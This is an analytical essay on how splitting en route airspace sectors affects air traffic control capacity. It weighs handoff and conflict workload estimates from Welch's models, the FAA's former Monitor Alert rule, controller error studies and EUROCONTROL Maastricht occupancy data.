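Handoffs predicted workload better in a simulation that Stein ran in 1985. Ten controllers pressed one of ten buttons every minute to rate their workload. Four traffic measures together predicted the ratings with a multiple correlation of 0.85. The crowding of aircraft into a small space entered the equation first, followed by outbound handoffs, the total number of flights, and inbound handoffs. But a busy sector has more of all four, so we can't tell from this result how much eliminating handoffs would reduce workload.

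In 1989 Grossberg asked 97 controllers at the Chicago centre to rate twelve possible sources of difficulty, and frequent coordination was among the five they cited most. A 1993 study at Jacksonville also listed coordination as a factor, but the three factors that best predicted overall complexity were complicated routes, the spacing of arrivals and departures, and congested radio frequencies. Handoffs add to radio congestion, so that third factor may include some of their effect.

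*User-Efficient Airspace Boundary Specification for Air Traffic Control Facilities* goes further and calls coordination the second-largest contributor to complexity, citing the 1995 review. The review contains no such ranking, and Mogford and colleagues recommend further research on how much weight each factor deserves. None of these studies split a sector and measured coordination before and after.

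### The Monitor Alert rule

For more than twenty years, the FAA treated handoffs as the main limit on a sector in its Monitor Alert rule. *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014) explains that the FAA's traffic management system predicts the traffic in each sector minute by minute. The system declares an alert for any 15-minute interval in which predicted demand exceeds the sector's Monitor Alert value.

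The baseline values in the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) depended only on transit time, averaged over weekdays between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. A 3-minute sector could hold 5 aircraft, a 6-minute sector 10, and any sector of 11 minutes or more 18. Up to 11 minutes, each value equaled the transit time divided by 36 seconds, rounded to a whole aircraft. In effect, one aircraft could enter every 36 seconds, or 100 an hour, however small the sector.

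When a centre halved a 12-minute sector across the flow, capacity rose from 18 aircraft to 20. Splitting it further into four 3-minute sectors would add nothing, because each could hold 5 aircraft, for the same total of 20. The first split added 2 only because the rule capped the undivided sector at 18, although the 36-second spacing would have allowed 20.

For long sectors, the same cap made splitting appear to double capacity: a 24-minute sector could hold 18 aircraft, and its two halves could hold 36. If managers used their leeway to add three aircraft to every sector, the totals for the 12-minute sector would be 21, 26 and 32, so splitting could add more capacity in practice than the baseline table shows.

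The FAA has since dropped the table. *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) explains that the old method dated from 1995, ignored differences in workload and complexity between sectors, and did not cover frequently used combinations of sectors. *JO 7210.3AA CHG 3* (2019) made the change part of the FAA's standing order. The current text, *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, takes baseline values from a workload-based model and requires traffic managers and representatives of the area concerned to agree on any adjustment. The FAA developed the new method with MITRE. *Workload-Based Capacity for Air Traffic Management* describes a MITRE model of this type, which combines the time controllers spend on tasks with a workload threshold. The totals of 18, 20 and 20 therefore reflect the rule in force when Welch's group collected its traffic data and are not evidence of today's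 limits.

### From 46 seconds to 3.2

In 2008 Welch and colleagues calculated the handoff time per flight that the table implied. If handoffs are a team's only work and the team reaches capacity when it is busy 80% of the time, it must spend 28 seconds on handoffs for each flight. Other estimates range from about 3 seconds to 46.

| Estimate | Handoff time per flight | Work counted separately |
|---|---|---|
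| Schmidt's simulations, 1970s | 28 s or 46 s, depending on the type of sector | Conflicts |
| Fit of 2007 | 15 s | Conflicts, chores, a little recurring work |
| Fit of 2008 | 28 s | Conflicts, chores |
| Fit of 2015, handoffs only | 26.5 s | None |
| Fit of 2015, without altitude changes | 4.8 s | Conflicts, recurring work |
| Fit of 2015, full version | 3.2 s | Conflicts, recurring work that rises with altitude changes |

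The estimates differ partly because "handoff" covers different things. Schmidt's figures include all routine work on a flight. In the 2007 version, Welch and colleagues counted accepting the aircraft, the first call, learning the flight plan and initial route planning.

The larger reason is that nobody in Welch's group timed a handoff. They knew how many aircraft were present when teams appeared to be full, and their fit divides 80% of the team's time among whatever kinds of work the equation includes. A full sector with 17 aircraft and a transit time of 10 minutes receives a new aircraft every 35 seconds. If handoffs are the only work in the equation, each must take 28 seconds. If recurring work takes 48% of the team's time, as it does with the 2015 values, at most 11 seconds per flight remain for handoffs and conflicts combined.

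Conflicts and handoffs trade off in the same way. Between 2007 and 2008, the group lowered the assumed closing speed of conflicting aircraft from 440 to 200 knots, while the fitted time to resolve a conflict rose only from 50 to 62 seconds. The separation lost in each conflict therefore fell from 6.1 to 3.4 nautical miles. Assigning less work to conflicts left room for a longer handoff time, which may explain part of its rise from 15 to 28 seconds.

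The 2008 and 2015 fits give nearly the same workload for an average sector, which flights take 872 seconds to cross. With the 2015 values, a level flight requires 3.2 seconds of handoff work and 24.7 seconds of recurring work during that time, or 27.9 seconds in total. With the 2008 values, it requires 28 seconds of handoff work and no recurring work. The fits differ only when a centre cuts that sector in half across the flow. Each team then spends 28 seconds on the flight according to the 2008 fit, but 15.6 seconds according to the 2015 fit, because the teams share the recurring work. Counts from undivided sectors can therefore be nearly useless for choosing between the fits, unless the sectors differ enough in transit time.

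Welch discusses this ambiguity in *En Route Sector Capacity Model*. The full version of the model has more unknowns than it needs to fit the data, so infinitely many combinations would fit equally well if the unknowns could take any value. Welch allowed only a grid of values, which produces a single best combination. Another 38 combinations had errors within 1% of the best, with handoff times from 1.6 to 5.8 seconds. Recurring work dominates in all 38. Handoffs take more time than conflicts in one of the two extreme combinations and less in the other, and the capacities these two give for some sectors with short transit times differ by as much as five aircraft. Welch dismisses both because more than thirty combinations fit better, and concludes that analysts can use the best one with confidence.

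That confidence seems justified for predicting the capacity of an average sector, but less so for predicting the effect of a split. A margin of 1% is only 0.06 aircraft, and the grid produces a single answer without adding any information about handoffs. Repeated splitting also creates sectors with short transit times, where the combinations differ most. The range from 1.6 to 5.8 seconds does not include the 14 seconds the group obtained from the same sector-days two years earlier.

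The 3.2 seconds also can't be the full time a handoff takes, because MITRE allows 9.5 seconds just for accepting an aircraft and taking the pilot's first call. Some of that time may overlap with other tasks, and some may count as recurring work in Welch's fit. But if part of the recurring work actually occurs once per sector, the 2015 version overstates the gain from splitting.

### The same sector with 28-second handoffs

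The 2008 values give a much lower estimate of what splitting can achieve. They set aside 10% of the team's time for chores, which leaves 70%, and include no recurring work. For the invented sector of 20,000 cubic nautical miles with a transit time of 1,200 seconds, the equation becomes

28N/T + 7.94N²/Q = 0.7

The constant 7.94 comes from the 62 seconds per conflict, the closing speed of 200 knots, and the same distances of 7 nautical miles and 1,000 feet as before. As in the earlier example, the centre always cuts across the flow.

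| Sectors | Aircraft in each | Total aircraft | Gain per added team | Share of each team's time on handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 21.9 | – | 51% |
| 2 | 12.4 | 24.8 | 2.9 | 58% |
| 4 | 6.7 | 26.9 | 1.1 | 63% |
| 8 | 3.5 | 28.3 | 0.3 | 66% |

The starting total is almost the same as with the 2015 values. But the second team now adds 3 aircraft instead of 16, and seven extra teams together add between 6 and 7.

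These totals can't exceed 30 aircraft. When every cut runs across the flow, every flight passes through every sector, so each team has to hand off all the traffic. Additional teams can take over conflicts, but they don't reduce any other team's handoffs. At 28 seconds per flight, a team that did nothing else could hand off 90 flights in its 42 working minutes per hour, and a row of such teams can't pass more than that. With a 20-minute crossing, 90 flights an hour means 30 aircraft in the airspace at a time.

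The 2015 values also imply a ceiling, but it is about 277 aircraft, or more than 800 flights an hour. Other limits would apply at much lower traffic levels.

Neither set of values produces the decline that Hopkin warned of, because both keep the handoff time fixed however small the sectors become. With the 2008 values, a slightly longer handoff would cause the decline. If eight teams needed 30 seconds per flight instead of 28 because they had to negotiate more often, they would hold 26.6 aircraft, slightly fewer than four teams with 28-second handoffs. With the 2015 values, the handoff time would have to rise from 3.2 seconds to more than 9 before eight teams did worse than four.

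### Cutting along the flow

A centre can avoid much of this loss of capacity by splitting the sector along the flow of traffic. If no flight crosses the new boundary in the invented sector, each half keeps the full transit time of 20 minutes. With the 2008 values, each half can then hold 18.4 aircraft, or 36.9 in total, compared with 24.8 for a split across the flow. The direction matters far less with the 2015 values, which give totals of about 40 for a split along the flow and 38 for one across it.

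Real traffic seldom runs in one direction. If half the flights crossed the lengthwise boundary, the average stay in each sector would fall to 800 seconds, and the two sectors together would hold about 30 aircraft with the 2008 values. Cutting the original sector once in each direction makes four sectors of the same shape, which together hold 43.7 aircraft. This is exactly twice the undivided total, as the square-root law predicts.

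A horizontal split like Jacksonville's has the same advantage for cruising flights, but climbing and descending flights still have to cross the new boundary.

Air traffic managers already lengthen sectors along busy routes for this reason, according to *En Route Sector Capacity Model*. Welch adds that they can also raise the number of aircraft a sector holds by sending flights through S-turns or holding patterns. Longer stays mean fewer handoffs per minute, but delaying aircraft this way doesn't serve more flights.

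### Electronic handoff and data link

Electronic handoff, which the FAA already uses, has removed most of the routine conversation between controllers. The pilot still has to change frequency, and by MITRE's estimates the radio exchanges for this take far longer than the 1.3 seconds for the electronic step. Controllers could shorten these exchanges by sending the new frequency to the cockpit as a text message over data link.

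How much capacity that would add depends on the disputed handoff time. Halving that time would raise the combined capacity of two sectors split across the flow from 25 to 37 aircraft with the 2008 values, but only from 38 to 40 with the 2015 values. Welch thinks the benefit is small and suggests that this may explain why progress in automating handoffs has been slow. He argues that there is little to gain in good weather, when coordination between sectors is fairly straightforward, and that handoffs become harder to automate in hazardous weather.

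## Conflicts and the smallest workable sector

Splitting a sector also makes its conflicts harder to resolve. Welch's formula accounts for the extra conflicts that come with denser traffic, but it assigns the same work to every conflict regardless of sector size. A team with a small sector has less time to notice a conflict and less room to resolve it, and one of the two aircraft is more often under another team's control.

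### Less time and less room

Two aircraft might enter a square sector 60 nautical miles across at the same moment and level, one from the west and one from the south, both flying at 450 knots towards the centre. They start 42 miles apart and come within 5 miles of each other, the usual minimum separation, after about 212 seconds. In a sector 30 miles across, they come that close after 92 seconds. Halving the width cuts the time by more than half because the minimum separation stays at 5 miles.

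In the 2007 model by Welch and colleagues, handling a conflict includes detecting it, turning an aircraft, checking that the turn doesn't cause another conflict, and returning the aircraft to its route. Controllers in Schmidt's simulations took an average of 55 seconds to do this, though some of the work can wait until the aircraft have passed each other. A team in the larger sector could finish another minute-long task before starting on the conflict and still have time to spare, but a team in the smaller sector would have to start on it almost at once.

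The 80% limit on a team's workload may therefore be too generous for small sectors. When a team is that busy, tasks often have to wait, and a conflict in a small sector can't wait long. Welch uses the same limit for sectors of every size.

Planners can recover some of the lost time by studying flights before they arrive. But the neighbouring team controls an approaching aircraft until the handoff, so planners must call that team first to act early.

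A small sector also offers fewer ways to resolve a conflict. Suppose a controller turns an aircraft 30 degrees off its path until it is 5 miles to the side, then brings it back at the same angle. The aircraft covers more than 17 miles in its original direction before it rejoins its path. That is less than a third of the length of the 60-mile sector, but more than half that of the 30-mile one. The controller could change the aircraft's level instead, but a sector only 4,000 feet high has about four levels, and other traffic may occupy them. In an FAA study, *Static Sector Characteristics and Operational Errors*, Goldman, Manning and Pfleiderer (2006) also warn that changing sector boundaries might leave controllers with fewer options for manoeuvring aircraft.

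### Conflicts across a boundary

Suppose EZY770N is still in the South Sector, a few miles from the boundary, and another aircraft at the same level is converging on it from inside the West Sector. Each team controls one of the aircraft, so South's planner calls West's planner and they agree which aircraft will turn and in which direction. The team that turns its aircraft checks that the new path is clear, and if that path crosses the boundary, the other team checks its side too. Both teams then watch until the aircraft have passed each other.

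In the earlier example based on MITRE's task times, the conflict was inside one sector, and the split reduced each team's work on a flight to 71% of the single team's. If the conflict lies across the boundary and both teams spend the full 27.6 seconds on it, each team's work is 90% of the single team's, before counting the call between the planners.

Welch's formula leaves out this extra work. It counts an encounter across a boundary as half a conflict for each team, although both teams have to understand the whole situation and so can't divide the work between them. The error grows as sectors shrink, because a larger share of the traffic is then near a boundary.

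Teams can avoid some of these calls by keeping their aircraft at least 2.5 miles inside the boundary, so that any two aircraft on opposite sides are at least 5 miles apart. They can then use the strip along the edge only for aircraft that are crossing it. The strip takes up 16% of a square sector 60 miles across, 31% of one 30 miles across, and 56% of one 15 miles across.

Designers can also keep boundaries away from places where conflicts tend to occur. Rodgers, Mogford and Mogford (1998), in *The Relationship of Sector Characteristics to Operational Errors*, suggest that a boundary near a route intersection or heavy traffic flow could increase workload and errors. The more sectors a centre creates, the harder it is to keep boundaries away from all the busy intersections.

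### Whether handoffs or conflicts set the limit

The conventional view in air traffic control is that handoffs and coordination limit how small sectors can be. In *En Route Sector Capacity Model*, Welch traces this view to a 1989 MITRE report by A. D. Mundra and disputes it. Mundra's report describes terminal airspace, the area around airports, so it may not be a good guide to en route sectors.

Welch's group first challenged this view in 2008. In the model they fitted to traffic in the north-eastern United States, handoffs take up more of a full team's time than conflicts do in sectors larger than about 2,000 cubic nautical miles, and less in smaller ones. A sector of that volume could be 35 nautical miles square and 10,000 feet high.

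The 2015 version of the model gives a similar result. On average across all American sectors smaller than 2,000 cubic nautical miles, recurring work takes the most time with six aircraft or fewer, and conflicts take the most when the sector is nearly full. Conflicts take more time than handoffs even with two aircraft. Welch found much the same pattern in sectors that flights cross in less than five or ten minutes.

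Two fits made seven years apart reach the same conclusion from very different values, including handoff times of 28 and 3.2 seconds, so they support each other less than they seem to. The table applies both sets of values to an invented sector of 1,000 cubic nautical miles in which all aircraft fly level.

| Transit time | Capacity, 2015 values | Team's time on handoffs / conflicts | Capacity, 2008 values | Team's time on handoffs / conflicts |
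|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 8.3 aircraft | 22% / 34% | 2.7 aircraft | 64% / 6% |
| 5 min | 9.4 aircraft | 10% / 43% | 5.2 aircraft | 49% / 21% |
| 10 min | 9.9 aircraft | 5% / 47% | 6.9 aircraft | 32% / 38% |

With the 2015 values, conflicts take more time than handoffs in all three cases, but with the 2008 values they do so only if flights stay in the sector for about nine minutes or more. The threshold is about five and a half minutes if every aircraft is climbing or descending, because aircraft in the 2008 version then count as in conflict when they are within 2,700 feet vertically instead of 1,000. Conflicts could therefore dominate in the small sectors of the 2008 study only if flights stayed in them for a fairly long time.

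The dispute comes partly from treating small volume and short transit time as the same thing. Cutting a sector horizontally makes it thinner but no shorter. Traffic becomes denser while cruising flights stay as long as before, so conflicts take up a growing share of the team's time. Cutting across the flow instead increases the time spent on handoffs relative to conflicts. In the earlier example of repeated splits, handoffs took as much time as conflicts by the eight-sector stage, even with the 2015 values. Mundra's view could be right about short sectors and Welch's about thin ones.

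Another weakness of the 2008 study is its incomplete boundary database, which mainly affects small sectors. Where a working sector consisted of several blocks with different floors and ceilings, the database often covered only one. Welch and colleagues point out that the comparison between aircraft counts and calculated capacity was fair because both used the same boundaries. But a team that looks after several blocks can be fully occupied while one of them is nearly empty, and an aircraft can move between the team's blocks without a handoff. Counts from only one of those blocks therefore can't show what kept the team from taking more traffic.

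A wide range of conflict times fitted the 2008 data almost equally well. Welch and colleagues chose the shortest of the best-fitting times, which worked against their own conclusion because a longer time would have made conflicts look more important. Their estimate also depended heavily on how the model described the traffic. It was 104 seconds when they estimated transit times from the length of the sector, 82 seconds when they measured them, and 62 seconds once they allowed for climbing and descending aircraft.

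The group's earlier work was also closer to the conventional view. Schmidt's simulations had put handoff time at 46 seconds for low sectors with many arrivals, which would make handoffs the largest part of the work there. In 2007 Welch and colleagues estimated from traffic counts that handoffs took only about 20 seconds in low sectors, compared with 15 in higher ones. They still expected handoffs to dominate the work in low sectors that were not elongated or that had heavy traffic crossing from side to side.

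The 2015 study used better sector data, but sectors below 2,000 cubic nautical miles made up only a small fraction of its sample. It took its values for these sectors from a fit to sectors of all sizes, and that fit is least certain where transit times are short. The evidence supports Welch's claim that conflicts can limit small sectors, but it doesn't rule out that handoffs limit many of them. Recording how controllers in short, busy sectors divide their time would test this better than another fit to peak counts.

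### How small a sector can be in practice

Neither view gives a minimum sector size. In Welch's formula, capacity falls smoothly as a sector shrinks, and no size is too small to open. The practical limits come from factors the formula omits, such as the time a team needs to finish its work on an aircraft before passing it on.

Researchers who design sectors by computer have had to quantify some of these limits. *Propagators and Violation Functions for Geometric and Workload Constraints Arising in Airspace* (Flener and Pearson, 2014) lists the rules such programs use. One rule requires every flight to stay in a sector for a minimum time, for example two minutes, so that the coordination is worth the effort and the team can manage conflicts. Another requires flight paths to lie a minimum distance inside the sector, for example 10 nautical miles, so that a single team can handle each conflict.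 Both numbers are illustrations and don't come from measurements of controllers at work.

The programs don't apply these rules consistently either. *Automatic Airspace Sectorisation* (Flener and Pearson, 2012) surveys the published methods, and the first eight it describes date from 1998 to 2009. Two of them impose both a minimum time and a minimum distance, a third requires a reasonable average time in the sector, and the other five have no time or distance requirement.

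The table compares these rules with other practical limits for aircraft flying at 450 knots.

| Limit | Figure | Size it implies | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time in the sector | 2 minutes | 15 miles long | Designers' judgement |
| Shortest transit time in the FAA's former Monitor Alert table | 3 minutes, for 5 aircraft | 22.5 miles long | Past traffic management practice |
| Minimum distance from flight path to boundary | 10 miles | 20 miles wide, for a single route | Keeping each conflict within one sector |
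| Room for a full turn at a 25-degree bank | About 13 miles | 13 miles across | Physics of the turn |
| Radio frequency | One per open sector | None | Supply of channels |

Two minutes is also MITRE's threshold for passing an aircraft straight through, so the two sources may reflect the same rule of thumb. Three minutes was only where the FAA's table began, and it didn't prevent a centre from designing a shorter sector.

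The figure for a full turn matters when a controller has to hold an aircraft in place. It assumes no wind. At a slower 300 knots, the circle is less than half as wide, so sectors near airports, where aircraft fly more slowly, can be smaller than sectors for cruising traffic.

Radio limits how many sectors there can be more than it limits their size. Each team talks to its pilots on its own frequency, and nearby sectors can't use the same one without interfering. Towers, approach units and area centres share the aviation voice band from 118 to 137 MHz, which has 760 channels at the traditional spacing of 25 kHz. Narrower channels ease the shortage but don't reduce the number of times pilots have to change frequency.

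Separation distances alone would permit far more aircraft than these limits do. Welch and colleagues put the geometric limit at about one aircraft per 30 cubic nautical miles, roughly the volume of a cylinder with a radius of 7 miles and a height of 0.2 miles. Motionless aircraft at the legal minimum spacing would fit several times more tightly. The smallest sector that would satisfy both design rules for a single route is 15 miles long, 20 miles wide and 10,000 feet high, a volume of about 490 cubic nautical miles. At 30 cubic nautical miles per aircraft, it would hold 16. Welch's 2015 values would allow between six and seven, and the 2008 values between two and three.

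The smallest volume in the 2007 study, with one aircraft in 58 cubic nautical miles, isn't good evidence that a team can run a sector that small, although it seems to come close to the geometric limit. The figure comes from the same boundary database as the 2008 study, so the volume may be one block of a larger working sector. Also, a single aircraft gives a high density in any volume that is small enough.

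The FAA's traffic limits were also unreliable for small sectors. In the north-eastern airspace that Welch and colleagues studied in 2007, the most common limit, called the Monitor Alert value, was 15 or 16 aircraft in both large and small sectors. Sixteen aircraft in a sector of 1,000 cubic nautical miles would be more than ten times as dense as the traffic in an average sector. The FAA could keep these limits because traffic in the smallest sectors seldom came near them.

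### Sector size and controllers' errors

If small sectors leave too little time and room, controllers there might lose the required separation between aircraft more often. The FAA calls such a loss an operational error, and its researchers have looked for a link between these errors and sector size at two centres.

Rodgers and Mogford's team examined 85 errors in the 45 sectors of the Atlanta centre between June 1992 and June 1995. Fifteen sectors had no errors, 22 had one to three, and 8 had four or more. The 8 sectors with the most errors were significantly smaller than the other 37 (p = 0.014). But when the team compared all three groups, they found no significant difference in size, probably because the sectors with few or no errors varied so much in size. They describe the study as exploratory and warn that running so many statistical tests on the same data makes chance findings more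 likely.

Goldman and colleagues examined 134 errors that occurred in 40 sectors at the Indianapolis centre between December 2000 and May 2003. Smaller sectors had more errors, though the correlation was weak (−0.31, p = 0.049). The link was stronger after adjusting for altitude (standardised coefficient −0.56). High sectors tended to be larger than low ones but also had more errors, which had hidden part of the effect of size. Size, altitude and the number of major airports together accounted for 43% of the variation in errors between sectors. *Relationship of Complexity Factor Ratings With Operational Errors* (Pfleiderer, Manning and Goldman, 2007) reports a multiple correlation of 0.70 for size and altitude alone, which corresponds to about half of the variation. That study was also of Indianapolis, so it doesn't show that the link holds elsewhere.

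The same pattern at two centres is some evidence that small sectors are more prone to errors, but neither study divided its error counts by the number of flights. Centres create small sectors where traffic is busy and complicated, so those sectors would probably have more errors whatever their size. Goldman and colleagues acknowledge that size may be a proxy for other features of the traffic. In their preliminary analysis, the average number of aircraft and the number of heading changes explained most of the variation in sector size, but they had too little data to draw conclusions.

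The studies also provide little evidence about the smallest sectors. The smallest at Atlanta was 4,695 cubic miles, well above the 2,000 cubic nautical miles at issue in the dispute over handoffs and conflicts. At Indianapolis, 72 of the 134 errors occurred in sectors of 5,000 to 10,000 cubic nautical miles and only 3 in smaller ones. These counts don't give an error rate without the number of sectors and flights in each size range.

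Boundary conflicts are largely missing from the Atlanta results. Rodgers and colleagues started with 103 error reports and left out 13 because they involved more than one sector. Those are the errors an extra boundary would be most likely to cause. Among the 85 errors they kept, coordination was a factor in 11%. They cite a review of American error records from 1969 to 1980 which found that coordination was a direct or contributing cause in 27% to 54% of errors, though that review also covered terminal airspace.

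Overload doesn't seem to explain most of the errors. The sector held an average of about 8 aircraft at both centres, roughly half the capacity of an average sector in Welch's 2015 model. Investigators judged that the controller was unaware of the developing error in 73% of the Atlanta cases and 82% of the Indianapolis cases. In Atlanta sectors with more errors, most of the increase came from errors the controller hadn't noticed. This fits the idea that small sectors give controllers too little warning, but neither study directly compared awareness in small and large sectors.

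The best predictors of errors at Atlanta were congested radio frequencies and the influence of restricted airspace, which together explained 31% of the variation. The predictive equation did not include sector size. Both predictors could still be related to the drawbacks of splitting sectors, since frequent handoffs add radio traffic and restricted airspace limits the room to turn, much as a nearby boundary does.

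Later FAA studies dealt with the lack of a baseline by comparing errors with routine traffic. *Prediction and Classification of Operational Errors and Routine Operations Using Sector Characteristics* (Pfleiderer and Manning, 2007) used predictors such as the average time an aircraft spent under control, the distances between aircraft and the number of handoffs. *Logistic Regression Analysis of Operational Errors and Routine Operations Using Sector Characteristics* (Pfleiderer, Scroggins and Manning, 2009) analysed low and high sectors separately, using only characteristics that change with the traffic. Neither study included sector size among its predictors, so it is still an open question whether a smaller sector makes errors more likely under the same traffic.

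## What European control centres recorded as they opened more sectors

A centre that runs the same airspace with two teams at some hours and six at others offers a better comparison than sectors in different places, which most of the evidence so far relies on. EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which controls traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany, has minute-by-minute records going back to 2011 of which sectors were open and where every flight was. *ACC Capacity, Cost and Overload Avoidance Trade-Offs* (Wangnick, 2020) used these records to examine how much traffic the centre handled with each additional team.

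### Maastricht's three sector groups

The centre divides its airspace into three groups, Brussels, DECO and Hannover, and configures each largely independently. Brussels and Hannover have four areas each and DECO has three. Each area usually has a low and a high layer, which makes eight elementary sectors each in Brussels and Hannover and six in DECO.

The same number of teams can share a group in different ways. In a Brussels layout called B4.5, one team takes the upper layers of the western areas and another takes the lower layers. Two more teams each take one eastern area at all heights. The centre plans its layouts from predicted traffic and adapts them about every 30 minutes during the day.

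Wangnick measured traffic by average occupancy, which is the total time flights spend in a sector divided by the time the sector is open. If flights spend a combined 540 minutes in a sector during one hour, its average occupancy is 9. In 2017 Maastricht averaged 8.4 aircraft per open sector, up to twice the figure at comparable centres with similar staffing.

The number of aircraft per sector was highest when a group was split in two. Further splits raised the group's total, but the average per sector fell by more each time. The groups mostly ran with four teams, though DECO also often ran with three and Brussels with five. DECO, which has more airspace, handled more traffic than the other two groups, and Brussels was the most constrained.

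Two experiments with a third layer had opposite results. In DECO, a five-sector layout with an extra layer in the west raised the group's average occupancy above 50 in 2019, or more than 10 aircraft per sector. In Brussels, a seven-sector layout with an extra layer in the east, used temporarily in 2017, had a lower average occupancy for the whole group than six sectors did, which means the average per sector fell by more than a seventh.

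Wangnick concludes that splitting sectors is beginning to reach its limits in the densest airspace. In Wangnick's view, staff shortages are no longer the main cause of delays there at the busiest times, and only raising the capacity of each sector, for instance through automation, would reduce those delays.

### Demand and capacity in the same numbers

A centre opens sectors because traffic is heavy, so the average occupancy with four sectors open comes from hours busy enough to need four, and reflects demand as well as capacity. This is clearest for groups run as a single sector, which held fewer aircraft per team than groups split in two. Handoffs and conflicts can't explain this difference. The centre merges a whole group mainly at night, when there is little traffic, but it still needs a team for each group because each controller is licensed for only one.

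Demand is a less convincing explanation for the fall from two sectors onwards. If every team could handle 12 aircraft however many sectors were open, and the centre opened another sector only when the existing ones were full, two open sectors would hold between 12 and 24 aircraft in total, or 6 to 12 each. Four would hold between 36 and 48, or 9 to 12 each. The average per sector would therefore tend to rise with the number of sectors. At Maastricht it fell, which suggests that the centre opened further sectors while the existing ones each held fewer aircraft than a sector could handle when only two were open. The most likely reason is that smaller sectors have lower limits, as Welch's model predicts.

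Layouts with many sectors could have lower average occupancy for other reasons, even if each team could handle as much as before. Centres open sectors before a peak and keep them open for a while afterwards. Thunderstorms or military exercises can force a split when traffic is only moderate, and a single busy corner can require another team while the rest of the group is quiet.

These explanations matter most for the seven-sector layout in Brussels, where the European data come closest to showing a decline in total capacity. The centre used this layout only temporarily, and Wangnick doesn't report whether traffic and weather were similar in the hours with six sectors and the hours with seven. The study also leaves out delay. If flights were waiting on the ground to enter the seven sectors, the low total would point to low capacity. If none were waiting, the seventh team may have had too little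 traffic. The record is good evidence that the extra layer brought little benefit, but weaker evidence that it reduced capacity.

A change in how often a centre uses each layout can also change its overall average. Between 2017 and 2019, average occupancy rose by less than one aircraft per sector for each number of open sectors, except four, where it fell slightly. Yet the average for the whole centre rose from 8.3 to 9.3. Wangnick attributes this to slightly higher capacities in layouts with two and three sectors, which let the centre use them more often in place of less efficient layouts with four, five or six. A shortage of controllers could produce the same pattern, because it would also make the centre handle the same traffic with fewer sectors. Without data on delay, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

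### How fast the cost rises

The centre's costs include controllers who are on duty but not at a screen. Wangnick found that each open sector required about 3.3 controllers on duty, although only two work it at any moment. The others presumably cover breaks and changes of shift. Opening a sector for 12 hours therefore takes about 40 hours of duty, or five eight-hour shifts. Supervision adds about two controllers for the whole centre, however many sectors are open.

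Each additional sector therefore needs roughly the same number of controllers, but the amount of traffic it makes room for varies. In the earlier example of a sector of 20,000 cubic nautical miles, a second team added capacity for 16 aircraft with Welch's 2015 values and 3 with the 2008 values. At 3.3 controllers per team, each additional aircraft would require 0.2 controllers with the 2015 values and 1.1 with the 2008 values.

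Wangnick plots the number of controllers against the average occupancy of each group and calls the relationship "seemingly exponential". The study concludes, without the qualifier, that the cost of capacity grows exponentially. Exponential growth means that each additional aircraft raises the number of controllers by the same percentage. Under the square-root law, the number of teams grows with the square of the traffic, which is slower in the long run.

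Over the range that Maastricht uses, the square-root law is hard to distinguish from a rule in which each additional aircraft requires about 6% more teams. The table has a column for each, using an invented group that holds 25 aircraft with two sectors and 43.3 with six.

| Sectors open | Total aircraft, square-root law | Total aircraft, exponential cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 31.8 |
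| 4 | 35.4 | 36.5 |
| 5 | 39.5 | 40.3 |
| 6 | 43.3 | 43.3 |

The columns never differ by more than 1.2 aircraft, which is far less than the effects of weather and demand on the recorded averages. They diverge only well beyond six sectors. Doubling the traffic from 43.3 aircraft would take 24 teams under the square-root law and about 81 if the number of teams needed grew exponentially with traffic. Wangnick's charts support the claim that each additional aircraft requires a larger increase in teams than the one before, but each group has too few points to show that the growth is exponential.

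Even if the number of teams needed grew exponentially with capacity, there would be no ceiling, because total capacity would keep rising slowly as the centre added teams. If opening the seventh sector really did lower the total in Brussels, neither curve fits that centre.

### Random arrivals

Maastricht's sectors hold about 9 aircraft on average, but the centre's limits for deciding when to open or close a sector are nearly twice as high. Wangnick attributes this gap to flights arriving irregularly. Flow managers can control how many flights enter a sector in an hour, but late take-offs, differences in climb and earlier controllers' instructions change exactly when each flight enters.

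As a result, the number of aircraft in most sectors closely follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern for events that occur independently at a steady average rate. The standard deviation of this distribution is the square root of its mean. A sector that averages 9 aircraft therefore has a standard deviation of 3, and it holds 16 or more about 2% of the time. If its limit were 18, it would exceed that limit for about three and a half minutes a day. If the average rose to 12, it would exceed the limit for 54 minutes a day.

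In one sector that Wangnick examined, minute-by-minute traffic counts exceeded the limit for sustained traffic 1.3% of the time and the limit for short peaks 0.3% of the time. Wangnick concludes that average traffic must stay near half of what a team can safely handle, so a centre that assigns traffic by airspace has to leave about half of each team's capacity unused on average.

Splitting a sector makes this loss worse. In a large sector, a burst of traffic in the north often coincides with a lull in the south, so the team stays within its limit. After a split, the same burst can overload the northern team while the southern team has time to spare. Changing the sector layout every 30 minutes doesn't help much with bursts that last only a few minutes.

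The size of the effect can be calculated from the Poisson distribution. Suppose a centre accepts that a sector will exceed its limit 1% of the time. One sector with a limit of 18 can then average about 10.3 aircraft. Two sectors with limits of 9 can average only about 4.1 each, or 8.3 together, although their limits still add up to 18. At those averages, the chance that at least one of the two is over its limit is nearly 2%. To keep that combined risk at 1%, the centre would have to reduce the combined average to about 7.4.

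In practice, splitting a sector raises the sum of the limits, so the centre can still handle more traffic, but the gain is smaller than the rise in the limits. The next table uses capacities for the invented sector, taken from Welch's 2015 values and rounded to whole aircraft. It shows the average traffic at which each sector exceeds its limit no more than 1% of the time.

| Sectors | Limit of each | Sum of limits | Average total traffic | Average as a share of the limits | Average traffic gained per added team |
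|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 22 | 13.3 | 61% | – |
| 2 | 19 | 38 | 22.2 | 58% | about 9 |
| 4 | 15 | 60 | 32.7 | 55% | about 5 |
| 8 | 11 | 88 | 43.4 | 49% | about 3 |

From one sector to four, the sum of the limits grows by a factor of 2.7, but average traffic grows by a factor of only 2.5. From one sector to eight, the sum of the limits grows by a factor of 4.0 and average traffic by 3.3. Random arrivals would therefore produce diminishing returns even if handoffs took no time and conflicts were no harder to resolve in small sectors.

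The calculation assumes that traffic in each sector varies independently. When a wave of flights fills every sector in the group at once, a split loses less capacity, because an undivided sector would have no quiet half to offset the busy one. Traffic in some of Maastricht's sectors also deviates from a Poisson distribution in a way that lets them run closer to their limits.

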